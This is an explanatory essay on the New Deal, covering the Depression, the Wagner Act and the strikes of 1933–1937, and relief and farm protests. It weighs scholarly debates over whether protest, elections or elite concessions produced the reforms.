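# The New Deal as a case of elites conceding reforms under pressure, and its lessons for managing technological displacement

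## What was the New Deal, and what did business have to give up?

The New Deal was the set of laws, agencies and spending programs that the United States government created under President Franklin D. Roosevelt between 1933 and 1938 in response to the Great Depression. It protected the right to form unions, provided old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and public jobs for people out of work, paid farmers, and raised taxes on the rich. Organized business fought most of it. People who expect machines and software to displace large numbers of workers now point to the New Deal as a precedent for sharing the gains from that technology. How good a precedent it is depends on whether the owners and managers of the 1930s gave way and, if they did, why.

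Roosevelt had no single plan. Raymond Moley, one of his first advisers, remembered "a loose collection of many ideas", and the economic historians Fishback and Wallis use the passage to make the same point in *What Was New About the New Deal?* (2012). Some of the laws hurt business badly, some hurt it a little, and a couple paid parts of it handsomely.

### The collapse of 1929 to 1933

Richardson's *The Great Depression* dates the slump from August 1929 to March 1933. It hit bottom when the commercial banking system collapsed and Roosevelt, who had just taken office, closed the country's banks by declaring a national bank holiday. Real output, which is adjusted for price changes, fell by 8.6 percent in 1930, 6.5 percent in 1931 and 13.1 percent in 1932, according to a textbook from Cengage Learning (2014). By 1933 the economy was producing nearly a third less than in 1929.

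About one worker in four had no job by the usual estimate, though some accounts go as high as one in three. The St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?* (2013) counts 7,000 bank failures between 1930 and 1933, nearly a third of the country's banks, when deposits had no federal insurance. Consumer prices fell by 25 percent and wholesale prices by 33 percent. Falling prices hurt borrowers because their debts stayed fixed in dollars while their incomes shrank. Farmers had it worst, with their income dropping from $7 billion in 1929 to $2 billion in 1932.

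Private investment fell sharply too. Fishback and Wallis report, for example, that builders started more than 750,000 nonfarm homes in most years of the 1920s and around 100,000 in 1933. The drop in investment mattered politically because much of the influence of business over government rests on the fear that it will stop investing, and by 1933 it largely had.

### Who the business elites were

Business elites wanted different things. The business federations, chiefly the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, spoke for employers in national politics. Large industrial firms such as General Motors, U.S. Steel and Goodyear ran the mass-production plants, where unions were weakest and a union law would therefore change the most. Bankers had lost a third of their institutions by the start of 1933. Congress then rewrote the rules of finance in several acts, including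 the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from securities underwriting.

Southern planters were white landowners who grew cotton and tobacco with the labor of sharecroppers, families who worked a landlord's plot for a share of the crop. The planters' power was in Congress. The South elected only Democrats, so its members gained seniority, which determined who ran the committees. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, the political scientists Hacker and Pierson (2002) credit those members with influence far beyond the region's population or wealth.

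A minority of executives, the corporate moderates, worked with reformers. Gerard Swope of General Electric and Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak are often named among them.

### The laws, 1932 to 1938

| Date | Law or event | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1932 | Election | Roosevelt wins the presidency; Democrats win large majorities in both houses of Congress |
| May 1933 | Agricultural Adjustment Act | Pays farmers to plant less, so that crop prices rise |
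| May 1933 | Federal Emergency Relief Act | Starts large federal grants to the states to support people out of work |
| June 1933 | National Industrial Recovery Act | Lets each industry write a binding code on prices, output, wages and hours; section 7(a) gives workers the right to bargain through representatives they choose |
| Spring 1935 | Emergency Relief Appropriation Act | Funds the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which hires unemployed people for public projects |
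| May 1935 | Supreme Court ruling | Strikes down the National Industrial Recovery Act |
| July 1935 | Wagner Act | Protects the right to form unions and obliges employers to bargain with a union that most of their workers choose |
| August 1935 | Social Security Act | Creates federal old-age insurance, federal-state unemployment insurance and aid to the poor |
| August 1935 | Revenue Act | Raises taxes on large incomes, estates and gifts |
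| January 1936 | Supreme Court ruling | Strikes down the tax behind the farm program, which Congress soon revives with general revenue |
| 1937 | Supreme Court ruling | Upholds the Wagner Act |
| June 1938 | Fair Labor Standards Act | Sets the first national minimum wage, requires extra pay for long hours and bans child labor in manufacturing |

### What employers and the wealthy lost

Business gained a lot from the National Industrial Recovery Act. The government suspended antitrust law, as the Social Welfare History Project's *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)* explains, so firms could openly fix prices and divide up production. Lee's *The New Deal* counts 765 industry codes. Trade associations wrote most of them, and economists who study the codes tend to call them government-enforced cartels. In exchange, employers accepted minimum wages, limits on hours and the promise in section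 7(a), which on paper ended their freedom to choose whom they bargained with.

The farm law took money from one set of businesses and gave it to another. The original program was funded by a tax on mills, cotton gins and other processors, which they paid when they first handled a crop. The money went to landowners. In 1933, cotton farmers received $100 million for taking 10 million acres out of production. Farmers gave up some control over their fields, since cotton and tobacco growers who exceeded their limits faced heavy taxes. Still, for most crops, between 70 and 95 percent of farmers signed up. Sharecroppers lost out. *The Newest on the New Deal* (Fishback 2018) reports that large farms received a disproportionate share of the benefits, while the program reduced the demand for farm labor.

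Taxpayers paid for relief. Federal relief grants came to more than $2 billion in fiscal 1934, about 4 percent of national output, and taxes rose nearly as fast as spending through these years. Employers also stood to lose some authority, because a person with a public job can turn down a bad private one. The administration limited that loss by paying WPA workers roughly half the hourly rate on ordinary public works and keeping the agency out of manufacturing and retail. Even at those wages, the WPA employed only about three million of an estimated ten million unemployed.

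The Wagner Act cost employers almost nothing directly, but it took away a great deal of their authority. Before it, an employer could refuse to deal with a union even if nearly every worker had joined. Employers had also been free to spy on, interrogate, fire and blacklist union members, according to the National Archives' *National Labor Relations Act (1935)*. The act outlawed such interference and banned company unions, which firms set up and controlled to keep independent unions out. A new National Labor Relations Board held elections, and where a majority voted for a union, the employer had to negotiate with it over wages, hours and conditions but did not have to agree to its terms. Many large firms ignored the law until 1937 because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down.

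The Social Security Act mostly cost employers money. Under the *Social Security Act of 1935* (Social Security Administration, 1935), employer and worker each paid a pension tax of 1 percent on the first $3,000 of yearly pay from 1937, with the rate scheduled to rise to 3 percent each by 1949. Another title of the Act taxed employers of eight or more people to pay for unemployment insurance, at 1 percent of payroll in 1936, 2 percent in 1937 and 3 percent from 1938. An employer subject to both taxes therefore owed $15 for the pension and $45 for unemployment insurance on a worker earning $1,500 in 1938. Employers could credit what they paid into a state unemployment fund against up to 90 percent of the unemployment tax. A state that declined to set up a fund therefore saved its employers nothing, and by 1939 every state had a scheme. Firms with their own pension plans asked for an exemption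 from the federal one, but Congress in the end refused.

The Revenue Act was aimed at the rich themselves and drew a loud reaction. William Randolph Hearst, the newspaper owner, told his editors to write "Raw Deal" instead of "New Deal". But the act had little effect on fortunes. By Lee's figures, the richest 1 percent held 30 percent of the nation's wealth in 1933 and 33 percent in 1939.

The Fair Labor Standards Act cost low-wage employers money and stopped all covered employers from setting long hours at ordinary pay. The online textbook Who Built America?, in *Labor Democratizes America, 1935-1939*, notes that Congress pegged the minimum wage to the low pay of southern textile and lumber mills, so few workers got a raise from it in the 1930s. Those raises were mainly in the South. Some northern employers supported the law, and they stood to gain from it. Northern textile firms added workers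 afterwards, while their southern competitors cut them.

Southern planters gave up the least. The Wagner Act, the old-age and unemployment insurance programs and the Fair Labor Standards Act all left out farm workers and household servants. Fishback cites an estimate that, counting the self-employed, the old-age pension system excluded 65 percent of Black workers and 45 percent of native-born white workers.

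### Two kinds of power

Business had rarely lost before 1929, and a distinction that Hacker and Pierson use helps explain why it lost in 1935. Structural power is the influence business has without lobbying, because governments fear that firms will stop investing or move away. For example, a town council might drop a plan for a new local tax because its members worry that the big factory will leave, even though the factory's manager never called them. Instrumental power is the influence business gains by deliberate acts, as when the same manager pays for the mayor's campaign leaflets and gets the company lawyer a seat on the tax committee.

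Structural power can deter politicians from taking up a subject, but business needs lobbyists and allies in office to influence the wording of a law. Structural power is also greater when firms can move easily, and moving between American states is easy. Before the Depression, the states were responsible for social policy, and Hacker and Pierson argue that this is why there was so little of it. In 1929, about 1,000 people in the country received public old-age assistance, at a total cost of roughly $200,000.

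Their evidence has to be indirect, because when lawmakers hold back for fear of losing business, companies don't need to lobby and so leave no record of it. The pattern of state laws is still suggestive. Fifteen states passed minimum wage laws for women before the New Deal, but Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on publicity for enforcement. The Depression then weakened the structural power of business, because firms that had already stopped investing had little left to withhold, and companies could not escape a federal law by moving to another state. The instrumental power of business also shrank because the Republicans, the party closest to it, had lost control of Washington.

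### Persuaded, conceding or outvoted

The other pair of terms is genuine and strategic preferences. An actor's genuine preference is the outcome it would choose without constraints, while its strategic preference is the second-best outcome it backs because its first choice has become unattainable. Suppose a tenant wants her rent to stay the same, but her landlord announces that it will rise by either 5 or 10 percent, so she signs a petition for 5. Someone who saw only the petition might conclude that she favors higher rents.

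Employers favored some social laws from the start and came to support others only after they passed. In 1910 the National Association of Manufacturers surveyed 25,000 employers, and 95 percent favored automatic compensation for workplace accidents. They had good reason to want it, because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. Most business representatives opposed Wisconsin's unemployment insurance law, the first in the country, but the state's employers became enthusiastic backers after it passed and neighboring states began to consider costlier plans.

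Counting who supported a bill, or who won a fight over an amendment, can therefore be badly misleading about employers' power. If employers dislike every option under consideration, getting the mildest one is no great sign of strength. To judge their strength, one has to ask how the options they preferred were ruled out.

These terms help separate three outcomes that histories of the New Deal often conflate. An elite is persuaded when its genuine preference changes, so that it would keep the reform even without the pressure. An elite concedes when its genuine preference stays the same but refusing now looks worse than accepting, so it stops resisting or helps draft the reform to limit the damage. An elite is outvoted when it resists to the end and the law binds it anyway. General Motors had been outvoted by the autumn of 1935. It had lost in Congress, and it was stocking up on tear gas and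 hiring spies to watch union organizers while it waited for the Court to rule.

The same law could leave different firms in different positions, and a firm's position could change over the years. Later approval is especially hard to interpret. Employers who praise a law fifteen years after it passed may have come to believe in it. They may equally have decided that repeal was hopeless, or have softened how the law was administered until they could accept it. The firms it hurt may also have closed, so that those it suited are the ones that remain. Executives' statements about Social Security in 1950 are therefore weak evidence of what they wanted in 1935. Their private remarks from before reform looked inevitable are better evidence, as are their actions once the pressure eased.

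## How did strikes lead to a law protecting unions?

The strike wave of 1933 and 1934 brought union rights before Congress. A few politicians then decided what the new law, the Wagner Act, would require, and scholars still disagree over how much choice those politicians had. Some of the largest employers ignored the act for a year and a half, until the strikes of early 1937 made them deal with unions.

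### A right with no penalty behind it

Section 7(a) was in the recovery act of June 1933 partly because Robert Wagner, the Democratic senator from New York, threatened to withdraw his support for the whole bill without it. The section barred employers from interfering when workers chose their representatives, but it gave the government no effective way to enforce this ban.

The number of strikers rose from 324,000 in 1932 to 1.17 million in 1933, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2022, two labor writers, both sympathetic to the strikers, disagreed about how much section 7(a) contributed to the increase. Eric Blanc's *Revisiting the Wagner Act & its Causes* argues that federal policy helped set off the strikes, while Kim Moody's *Worker insurgency and the New Deal* gives more credit to the economy and the workers' own experience. The number of workers starting a strike each month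 grew sevenfold between February and June 1933, before section 7(a) could have had any effect. Manufacturing output rose by two-thirds between March and July, and workers strike more readily when their employers are busy. Output then fell, and in October the number of new strikers dropped by 71 percent.

Evidence from the San Francisco waterfront supports Blanc. A congressional report, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *Congress Investigates the 1934 San Francisco Strike*, describes a longshoremen's union that was "all but defunct" until the recovery act revived it. *Giving credit to the wrong class* (Moody, 2023) also quotes Blanc's reply to Moody's figures, which is that strikers began to focus on getting their unions recognized after section 7(a). Both men could be right, since section 7(a) may have changed what workers struck for more than how many of them struck.

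Employers responded by setting up company unions, which section 7(a) did not forbid. Company union membership grew from about 1.3 million in 1932 to between 2.5 and 3 million in 1934, according to an estimate Moody takes from a Brookings Institution study of the time. Independent unions gained a net 38,000 members over the same two years.

In August 1933 the administration created a National Labor Board, with Wagner as chairman, to settle disputes and hold union elections. Many employers ignored it. *The Wagner Act, Again* (Plotke, 1989) estimates from reports sent to Roosevelt in 1935 that employers obeyed labor board decisions against them at most a third of the time, and probably much less. Workers didn't rely on the board either. About 104,000 of them voted in its elections before a new board replaced it in July 1934, while 1.2 million struck in 1933 and 1934 for union recognition or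 a closed shop (a workplace that hires only union members). Wagner at first believed in friendly persuasion. According to Jorgenson's *Labor Law for Whom?*, his year as chairman convinced him that the government would have to use the force of law.

### The strikes of 1934

Strikes picked up again in the spring of 1934, and 1.47 million workers took part over the year. Radicals led three of the best-known strikes, and unemployed people often supported them.

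In Toledo, Ohio, workers went on strike at the Auto-Lite car parts plant. The governor sent in the National Guard, and two workers died in the clashes that followed. But the governor refused to reopen the plant under military protection, and Blanc considers that refusal decisive for the union's victory.

Teamsters Local 574, a truck drivers' local, led the Minneapolis strike. Its leaders were Trotskyists, communists who followed the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, and they had been organizing since 1930. In May the local's members armed themselves with clubs and fought the police in the streets, and in July they struck again. Governor Floyd Olson of the Farmer-Labor Party imposed military rule and had many of the local's leaders and activists arrested. He also ordered the National Guard to act against the leaders of the employers' organization, but the union suffered more. When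 a federal mediator demanded concessions from the union because "Washington insists" on a settlement, the union refused and went on to win. The local had about 7,000 members by the end of the year.

The longshoremen's strike in San Francisco grew into a citywide general strike. California's Republican governor, Frank Merriam, sent in the National Guard, and two strikers died. Federal officials were less hostile. Blanc quotes a historian of the strike who thinks the longshoremen won because these officials stayed neutral or at times helped them.

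Textile workers staged the largest strike of the year and lost. At least fourteen of them died in the South. In explaining the defeat, Blanc stresses the hostility of southern officials, while Moody blames union leaders for relying on the recovery administration and avoiding militant tactics. Francis Gorman, who had run much of the strike, came to a view similar to Moody's by 1936. He wrote that government "yields to that group which is strong enough to assert itself". Textile workers were also easier to replace than truck drivers who could stop a city's deliveries, so comparing the four strikes doesn't isolate the effect of officials' restraint.

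### Two bills, a year apart

Wagner's first bill to enforce union rights failed in June 1934. Roosevelt had shown little urgency about it. According to Plotke's notes on a White House meeting that April, he proposed a radically simplified version and leaned toward further study. Congress settled for a resolution that let Roosevelt create a new labor board, which still had no real power over employers. Only about 45,000 workers voted in the board's elections between July 1934 and January 1935.

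Wagner tried again in 1935, after the November 1934 elections had brought more liberal Democrats into Congress. The Senate passed his bill by 63 votes to 12 on May 16. On May 27, the Supreme Court struck down the recovery act, including section 7(a), in the Schechter case, leaving the federal government without a labor policy. The House then approved the bill without a recorded vote, and Roosevelt signed it on July 5.

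Business opposed the bill almost unanimously. Even the corporate moderates, some of whom had helped start the legislation, fought its final form, according to Domhoff's *The Rise and Fall of Labor Unions In The U.S.* The Communist Party also opposed it. When a party spokesman, William Dunne, testified that the bill served big business, Wagner answered that big business did "not seem to appreciate it". Members of Congress widely assumed that the Court would soon overturn this law as well, which may have made it easy for some of them to vote yes.

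### Defiance, Flint and the Court

Employers made the same assumption. The steel company Jones & Laughlin dominated Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which in 1928 had more than 10,000 registered Republicans and 35 registered Democrats. Goldfield and Melcher, in *Moments of Rupture*, report that in 1933 the company had organized men with submachine guns to break a strike in a nearby town. After the Wagner Act passed, it fired ten workers for union activity. According to the government's account in Lone Dissent's *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp*, the company took part in the hearing that followed only long enough to argue that the Act did not apply to it. When the new National Labor Relations Board disagreed, the company walked out.

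The United Auto Workers chose not to take General Motors to the board because its organizers were certain the company would ignore any ruling and were unsure they could win an election. Instead, late in 1936, small groups of workers seized several plants in Flint, Michigan, and stayed inside. A sit-down strike like this is hard to break because the employer cannot bring in replacements while strikers occupy the plant. General Motors needed the state to clear the buildings, but thousands of supporters came to Flint, and Governor Frank Murphy refused to have the National Guard evict the strikers.

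General Motors recognized the union in February 1937, nineteen months after the Wagner Act became law and two months before the Supreme Court upheld it. Congress had passed the act despite the company's opposition, and the company did not concede until 1937. U.S. Steel gave way soon afterwards without a strike. Its chairman, Myron Taylor, had watched events at General Motors and, as Moody reports, decided that even a victory over the union would not be worth the deaths, bad feeling, lost business and damaged property. Nothing in Moody's account suggests that Taylor had come to favor unions, so U.S. Steel's decision was also a concession.

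Other workers copied the Flint strike. The number of sit-down strikers rose from about 31,000 in February to 167,000 in March, and the auto union grew from 88,000 members in February to 254,000 by April.

On April 12, 1937, the Supreme Court upheld the Act in the Jones & Laughlin case, holding that Congress could protect trade between the states from "the paralyzing consequences of industrial war". Blanc thinks protest and politics together forced the Court to uphold it. The wave of sit-downs gave the justices a vivid example of industrial war, but Roosevelt was also threatening to add justices to the Court, and we can't tell from the dates alone which of these influenced the decision.

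| Year | Strikes | Strikers | Share of workers who struck | Union members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 841 | 324,000 | 1.8% | 3.05 million |
| 1933 | 1,695 | 1,168,000 | 6.3% | 2.69 million |
| 1934 | 1,856 | 1,467,000 | 7.2% | 3.09 million |
| 1935 | 2,014 | 1,117,000 | 5.2% | – |
| 1936 | 2,172 | 789,000 | 3.1% | 4.16 million |
| 1937 | 4,740 | 1,861,000 | 7.2% | 7.22 million |

The strike figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the membership figures from Moody, who gives none for 1935.

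### Did militancy force the law?

The political scientist Michael Goldfield (1989), in *Worker Insurgency, Radical Organization, and New Deal Labor Legislation*, argues that widespread unrest led to the law by making repression too risky. Farmers, students and the unemployed were protesting as workers went on strike, and Communists and other radicals were organizing a growing part of the unrest. On his account, politicians concluded that the safest way to restore order and stop communism from spreading was to give moderate unions legal protection. The 1934 election and Wagner's skill helped, but Goldfield thinks reformers would probably have lacked the strength to pass the law without the unrest.

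Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold answered him in *Explaining New Deal Labor Policy* (Skocpol, Finegold and Goldfield 1990). They argue that the law resulted mainly from the stronger position of liberal Democrats in Congress after 1934 and the failure of the recovery program. Wagner was ready to use this opening. He had been among the first members of Congress to build an independent staff and hire experts to draft bills, and he wanted to expand the labor movement rather than contain it. Skocpol and Finegold also argue that the timing counts against strikes as the main cause. Wagner's bill failed in 1934, when strikes were at their height, and passed in 1935, when the number of strikers had fallen by almost a quarter.

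Goldfield replied that the 1934 election was itself partly a result of the unrest, and that the bill was already certain to pass when the Court struck down the recovery act. The Senate vote of May 16 supports the second point. It doesn't quite rule out the recovery program as a cause, however, because the program had been losing support for a year before the Court's ruling.

Congress dropped the first bill in June 1934, before the worst of that year's strikes. The San Francisco general strike came in July, the decisive Minneapolis strike ran through July and August, and the textile strike began in September. The next Congress met in 1935, when the number of separate strikes was still rising and more than three times as many workers struck as in 1932. The timing therefore doesn't rule out strikes as a cause of the law. But that Congress was also the first to sit after the 1934 election, so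 the dates fit either explanation.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

If protest produced the liberal Congress, liberal Democrats should have gained most where strikes and demonstrations had been largest. Blanc points out that Goldfield offered no evidence that they did. The Depression could have driven some people to strike and others to vote for reformers, without the strikers influencing the voters. Moody, whose view is closer to Goldfield's, concedes that unions played no significant organized role in national elections before 1936.

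A larger share of the workforce struck in 1919 than in any year of the 1930s, and the government answered with repression. Goldfield argues that strikes achieved more in the 1930s because radicals were stronger and other protest movements magnified the strikes' effect. Blanc's membership figures count against the claim that radicals were stronger. Even on low estimates, the Socialists had about 70,000 members in 1919, the Communists 27,500 and the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a revolutionary union, 25,000. In 1934 the Socialists had 19,000 and the Communists 26,000, and the IWW had almost disappeared. Politicians may have cared more about the trend than the total, though, and by Moody's figures the Communist Party had more than tripled in size since 1930. Still, the repression in 1919 is evidence against the idea that enough militancy produces union rights by itself.

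The strikes of 1934 also count against Goldfield's claim that repression was no longer a realistic option. Southern officials used a good deal of repression and won. Olson and the governor of Ohio at least partly refrained from it, but Merriam did not. These differences suggest that officials could choose whether to use repression, and that their choices depended partly on whose votes they needed.

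Roosevelt's behavior is also a problem for Goldfield's view that fear of revolt drove the law. Plotke finds that Roosevelt hardly mentioned the bill in his main speeches of 1935 and issued only a modest statement when he signed it. He had received many letters urging him to act against the strikes, so if fear of revolt drove the law, we would expect him to have pushed hard for it.

The wording of the Act is harder to interpret. Goldfield believes its main purpose was to "constrain, limit and control" the labor movement. Blanc replies that a law with that purpose would have restricted strikes, but the Act expressly protected the right to strike. Congress could also have conceded much less, for example by encouraging company unions or backing only the older craft unions. The legal scholar Matthew Dimick, in *The Wagner Act* (2022), points to the Act's opening section, which presents the obstruction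 of commerce as the problem to be solved. Blanc argues that Wagner's lawyers chose that language to get the law past the Supreme Court, since Congress's power to regulate employers rested on its power over trade between the states. The Court's 1937 ruling upholding the Act suggests that this language helped.

Dimick's better argument is that a law can strengthen unions and tame them at the same time. Ahmed White (2026) develops this idea in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*. The progressives behind the New Deal's labor program, including Wagner, offered workers higher pay, benefits and an end to persecution. In return, workers would largely give up the fight over who controlled the work itself, including the machines and their pace. Many strikers in the early 1930s had wanted some of that control, through their own shop committees and limits on foremen's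 power, but the Act did not give it to them. If White is right, the law may also have served to contain unions, even though Wagner sincerely supported them.

Dimick thinks Blanc has misread Goldfield, who never claimed that militancy was the only cause. For Dimick, the question is whether the law would have passed without it. He compares the strikes to the match that lights a campfire. Wood and oxygen are necessary too, but people name the match as the cause because it comes last. This comparison weakens his case, because the election and the collapse of the recovery program both came after the strikes of mid-1934. Still, Blanc agrees with him that the strikes were necessary, and denies only that they were enough.

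The evidence best fits Plotke's conclusion, which credits the law to progressive liberals allied with a mass labor movement. The strikes forced Congress to do something about labor, and Wagner's persistence and the new Congress led to a strong law instead of one of the milder alternatives.

### What the law added once it was in force

Blanc and Moody also disagree about why unions gained about three million members in 1937. Moody credits strikes, since 1.2 million workers struck for recognition that year and only 390,000 voted in labor board elections. He adds that nearly two-thirds of the year's strikers walked out between January and May, before the Act had any legal standing. This slightly overstates his case, because he dates the Court's April ruling to May, but the victories at General Motors and U.S. Steel did come before the ruling.

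The labor board achieved little where unions could not stop production. In 1937 a new organizing committee tried to unionize the southern cotton mills, relying on board elections and hoping employers would cooperate. Mill owners ignored the board's rulings or delayed them in court, and by 1939 the union had organized 7 percent of the region's 350,000 mill workers. Strikes could fail too. In the summer of 1937 workers struck several smaller steel companies, known together as Little Steel, and the companies and police met them with lethal violence. Roosevelt responded by declaring "a plague on both your houses".

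Blanc's best evidence is that the board protected unions when strikes died down. It made employers rehire workers they had fired for union activity and acted against company spies and company unions. In 1938 and 1939 it certified 31 percent of unions based on signed membership cards, without an election that the employer could try to influence. Earlier unions had no such protection when a strike wave ended. They had grown to about five million members by 1920 but shrank to three million by 1932. In 1938 the number of strikers fell by nearly two-thirds, and the new industrial unions stopped growing and then lost members, but there was no collapse on the scale of the 1920s. By 1945 unions had almost 15 million members. The Second World War accounts for some of that growth, since it brought full employment and a government that wanted labor's cooperation. But the First World War had brought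 both too, and unions lost most of what they had gained from it within a few years.

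## What did the unemployed and the farmers win by protest?

Strikers have leverage because their employer needs them back at work. The unemployed have no work to stop, and a farmer who withholds his milk loses income while his competitors sell theirs. Both groups protested anyway, and on May 12, 1933, Roosevelt signed a relief act for the unemployed and the Agricultural Adjustment Act for farmers. The federal job programs ended within ten years, but landowners have received farm payments in some form ever since. The farm program that helped landowners also caused many of their tenant farmers to lose their place on the land.

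### Evictions, hunger marches and the Bonus Army

The Communist Party organized the unemployed early. On July 4, 1930, a convention of 1,320 delegates in Chicago founded a national Unemployed Council, according to the party's own history on the CPUSA website. Local councils in scores of cities demanded unemployment insurance, cash relief and public jobs at union wages. Much of their daily work was stopping evictions. Anna Taffler, a Communist organizer whose interview appears in History Matters' *I'm Going to Fight Like Hell*, joined the movement after facing eviction.

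When marshals put a family's furniture on the street, neighbors carried it back inside. The landlord then had to pay for a second eviction, and in 1931 he had little hope of finding a new tenant who could afford the rent. That August, Chicago police killed three Black men in a crowd resisting an eviction, and the mayor temporarily suspended evictions. Katz concludes in *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing* that the movement sometimes stopped individual evictions and sometimes got local and state governments to spend more on relief. The movement also trained people who later led unions.

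Marches on Ford and Congress went worse. In March 1932, several thousand people walked to Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit to ask for jobs and relief, and police and company guards shot and killed at least four of them. National hunger marches reached Washington in December 1931 and again a year later, but Congress gave the marchers nothing.

The Bonus Army was a larger protest, in which roughly 20,000 veterans of the First World War camped in Washington in the summer of 1932 to demand early payment of a bonus due in 1945. The House voted to pay, but the Senate refused by a wide margin. In late July, soldiers under General Douglas MacArthur drove the veterans out with tear gas, and their main camp burned down. Congress paid the bonus in 1936, over Roosevelt's veto, after years of lobbying by veterans' organizations. Fishback puts payments to veterans at about a fifth of federal grants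 between 1933 and 1939, twice the share that went to farmers.

### The relief that followed

Before the New Deal, local governments provided almost all public relief (Wallis, Fishback and Kantor 2006, *Politics, Relief, and Reform*). By 1932 many cities had run out of money for it. In July 1932, a week before the army cleared the veterans' camp, President Herbert Hoover signed a law that lent the states $300 million for relief. This was a concession, because he still thought relief was a local duty. Roosevelt then replaced the loans with grants and later with federal jobs.

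| Program | Dates | Form of help | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief loans to the states | From July 1932 | Loans for local relief | $300 million |
| Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA) | 1933–1935 | Grants to the states for cash and work relief | About $3 billion |
| Civil Works Administration (CWA) | November 1933–March 1934 | Temporary public jobs | About 4 million workers; just under $1 billion |
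| Works Progress Administration (WPA) | 1935–1943 | Public jobs, mostly for people on relief | 3.3 million workers at its peak in late 1938; more than $10 billion |

FERA benefits were small. Officials estimated a household's minimum budget based on its size, subtracted its income, and often paid less than the difference. Even so, Fishback reports that an extra $2 million of relief in a city, in 2000 dollars, was associated with one fewer infant death and 2.5 fewer deaths from infectious disease.

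### Did disruption win relief?

The best-known argument that protest won concessions comes from the social scientists Piven and Cloward (2009), in *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter first published in 1977. They argue that poor people usually obey the rules of institutions that treat them badly, but an economic collapse disrupts their daily routines and makes defiance possible. It also divides and confuses elites. If enough people then resist eviction or occupy relief offices, officials will pay to restore order. The poor have little else to bargain with, because they can't match other groups in money or lobbying.

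Piven and Cloward therefore argue that building organizations harms protest movements, because leaders who want dues-paying members and official recognition steer people away from the disruption that officials fear. In 1935 and 1936 the rival unemployed groups merged into the Workers Alliance of America, which lobbied Congress and took complaints to relief officials through agreed channels. Piven and Cloward think the movement lost its leverage as a result. The WPA's rolls fell from about three million in early 1936 to half that by the autumn of 1937.

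Chicago in 1932 fits the first half of the argument well. Its mayor, Anton Cermak, told a congressional committee that sending relief money now would be cheaper than sending federal troops later. But the city was also close to bankrupt. Cermak would have wanted federal money even without unrest, though the unrest gave him something to threaten Congress with.

Cermak's role also supports an objection in Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that the seriousness of a protest matters less than how much support its demands get from third parties. The article also checks Piven and Cloward's thesis against relief spending by city. Rochester, Buffalo, Portland and Racine were among the places that spent the most per person or paid the highest monthly benefits, but Piven and Cloward don't mention any of them in their discussion of protest. This is a rough check, since an omission from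 a book doesn't prove that a city was calm. Still, if disruption set the level of relief, one would expect more of the cities with generous relief to appear in that discussion.

The claim about organization is the weaker part of Piven and Cloward's argument. As *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* points out, they seem to treat disruption and organization as opposites, yet the Unemployed Councils were a party-backed organization that did much of the disrupting. The veterans' camp failed to win the bonus, but lobbying later succeeded. The WPA's rolls don't fit the pattern either, since they more than doubled between the autumn of 1937 and late 1938, well after the Workers Alliance had settled into lobbying. A sharp recession and a congressional election explain the increase better than a change in the movement's tactics.

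*United We Eat*, a Depression-era article reprinted by the Social Welfare History Project, records a different worry among social workers, who wondered whether the leagues of the unemployed would bring a new list of demands as soon as officials had met the old one. Officials who expect that have a reason to refuse the first request. Disruption also brought out Ford's guards and MacArthur's soldiers, and Piven and Cloward's theory has trouble explaining when officials will concede and when they will send in the police.

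### Need, votes and protest in the spending records

In *Can the New Deal's Three R's Be Rehabilitated?*, the economists Fishback, Kantor and Wallis (2002) studied in more detail where relief money went. They examined how each program's spending per person varied with hardship, income and past voting across more than 3,000 counties, while allowing for differences between states.

Relief spending was higher where need was greater, but votes also mattered. Where the 1930 unemployment rate was 10 percent higher (6.6 percent instead of 6, say), the WPA spent about 2.5 percent more per person and FERA about 1 percent more. FERA also spent more where retail sales had fallen furthest. Both programs favored counties where Roosevelt's share of the 1932 vote was well above the usual Democratic share. The voters he had gained there could easily have switched back.

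Need and political advantage are hard to separate because they overlapped so much. Fishback describes an analysis by the economist Robert Fleck in which a state's land area per person, its income and the fall in its income account for 89 percent of the differences between states in New Deal spending. Two political measures, swing voting and electoral votes per person, account for 78 percent on their own. When all five measures are analyzed together, each still has a sizable effect. Spending had not favored swing states under Hoover, but it did under Roosevelt, most strongly in FERA and the CWA, where Congress had let the president's officials choose who got the money.

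Crude patronage seems to have played a smaller part. *Old Patronage during the New Deal* finds that cities run by party machines got a lot of work relief, as did other cities in severe need, but no more than their share. Politicians had good reason to spend on relief even without rigging who got it. Kantor, Fishback and Wallis estimate that raising a county's relief and public works spending from nothing to the average of $277 per person increased its long-run support for Democrats by 10 percentage points.

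The county study has no measure of protest, so it can't refute Piven and Cloward. Protest was probably most common where unemployment was high, so some of the apparent effect of need could be an effect of protest. Comparing counties also shows only how officials divided the money, not whether marches in Chicago and Detroit persuaded Congress to spend more everywhere. The results do count against the idea that officials mainly used the money to quiet unrest place by place, since hardship and votes predict so much of the spending. Protest most plausibly affected the timing of federal relief in 1932 and 1933, when mayors and governors could use it to support their requests.

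### Farm strikes and penny auctions

In May 1932, farmers in Iowa founded the Farmers' Holiday Association under Milo Reno, a veteran farm organizer. They wanted the government to guarantee prices that covered their costs. That August, members blocked the roads into Sioux City and turned back trucks carrying milk and livestock. Prices hardly moved, because the blockades couldn't stop supplies from the rest of the country.

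The same farmers did much better against their creditors. A lender who foreclosed on a farm recovered part of the loan by auctioning the livestock, tools or land. At a "penny auction", neighbors filled the yard and kept outsiders from bidding, sometimes by hanging a noose in plain view. They bought each cow or plow for a few cents and gave it all back to the owner. The lender had paid for a foreclosure and received a few dollars. Early in 1933, several large life insurance companies, which held many Iowa mortgages, stopped foreclosing there.

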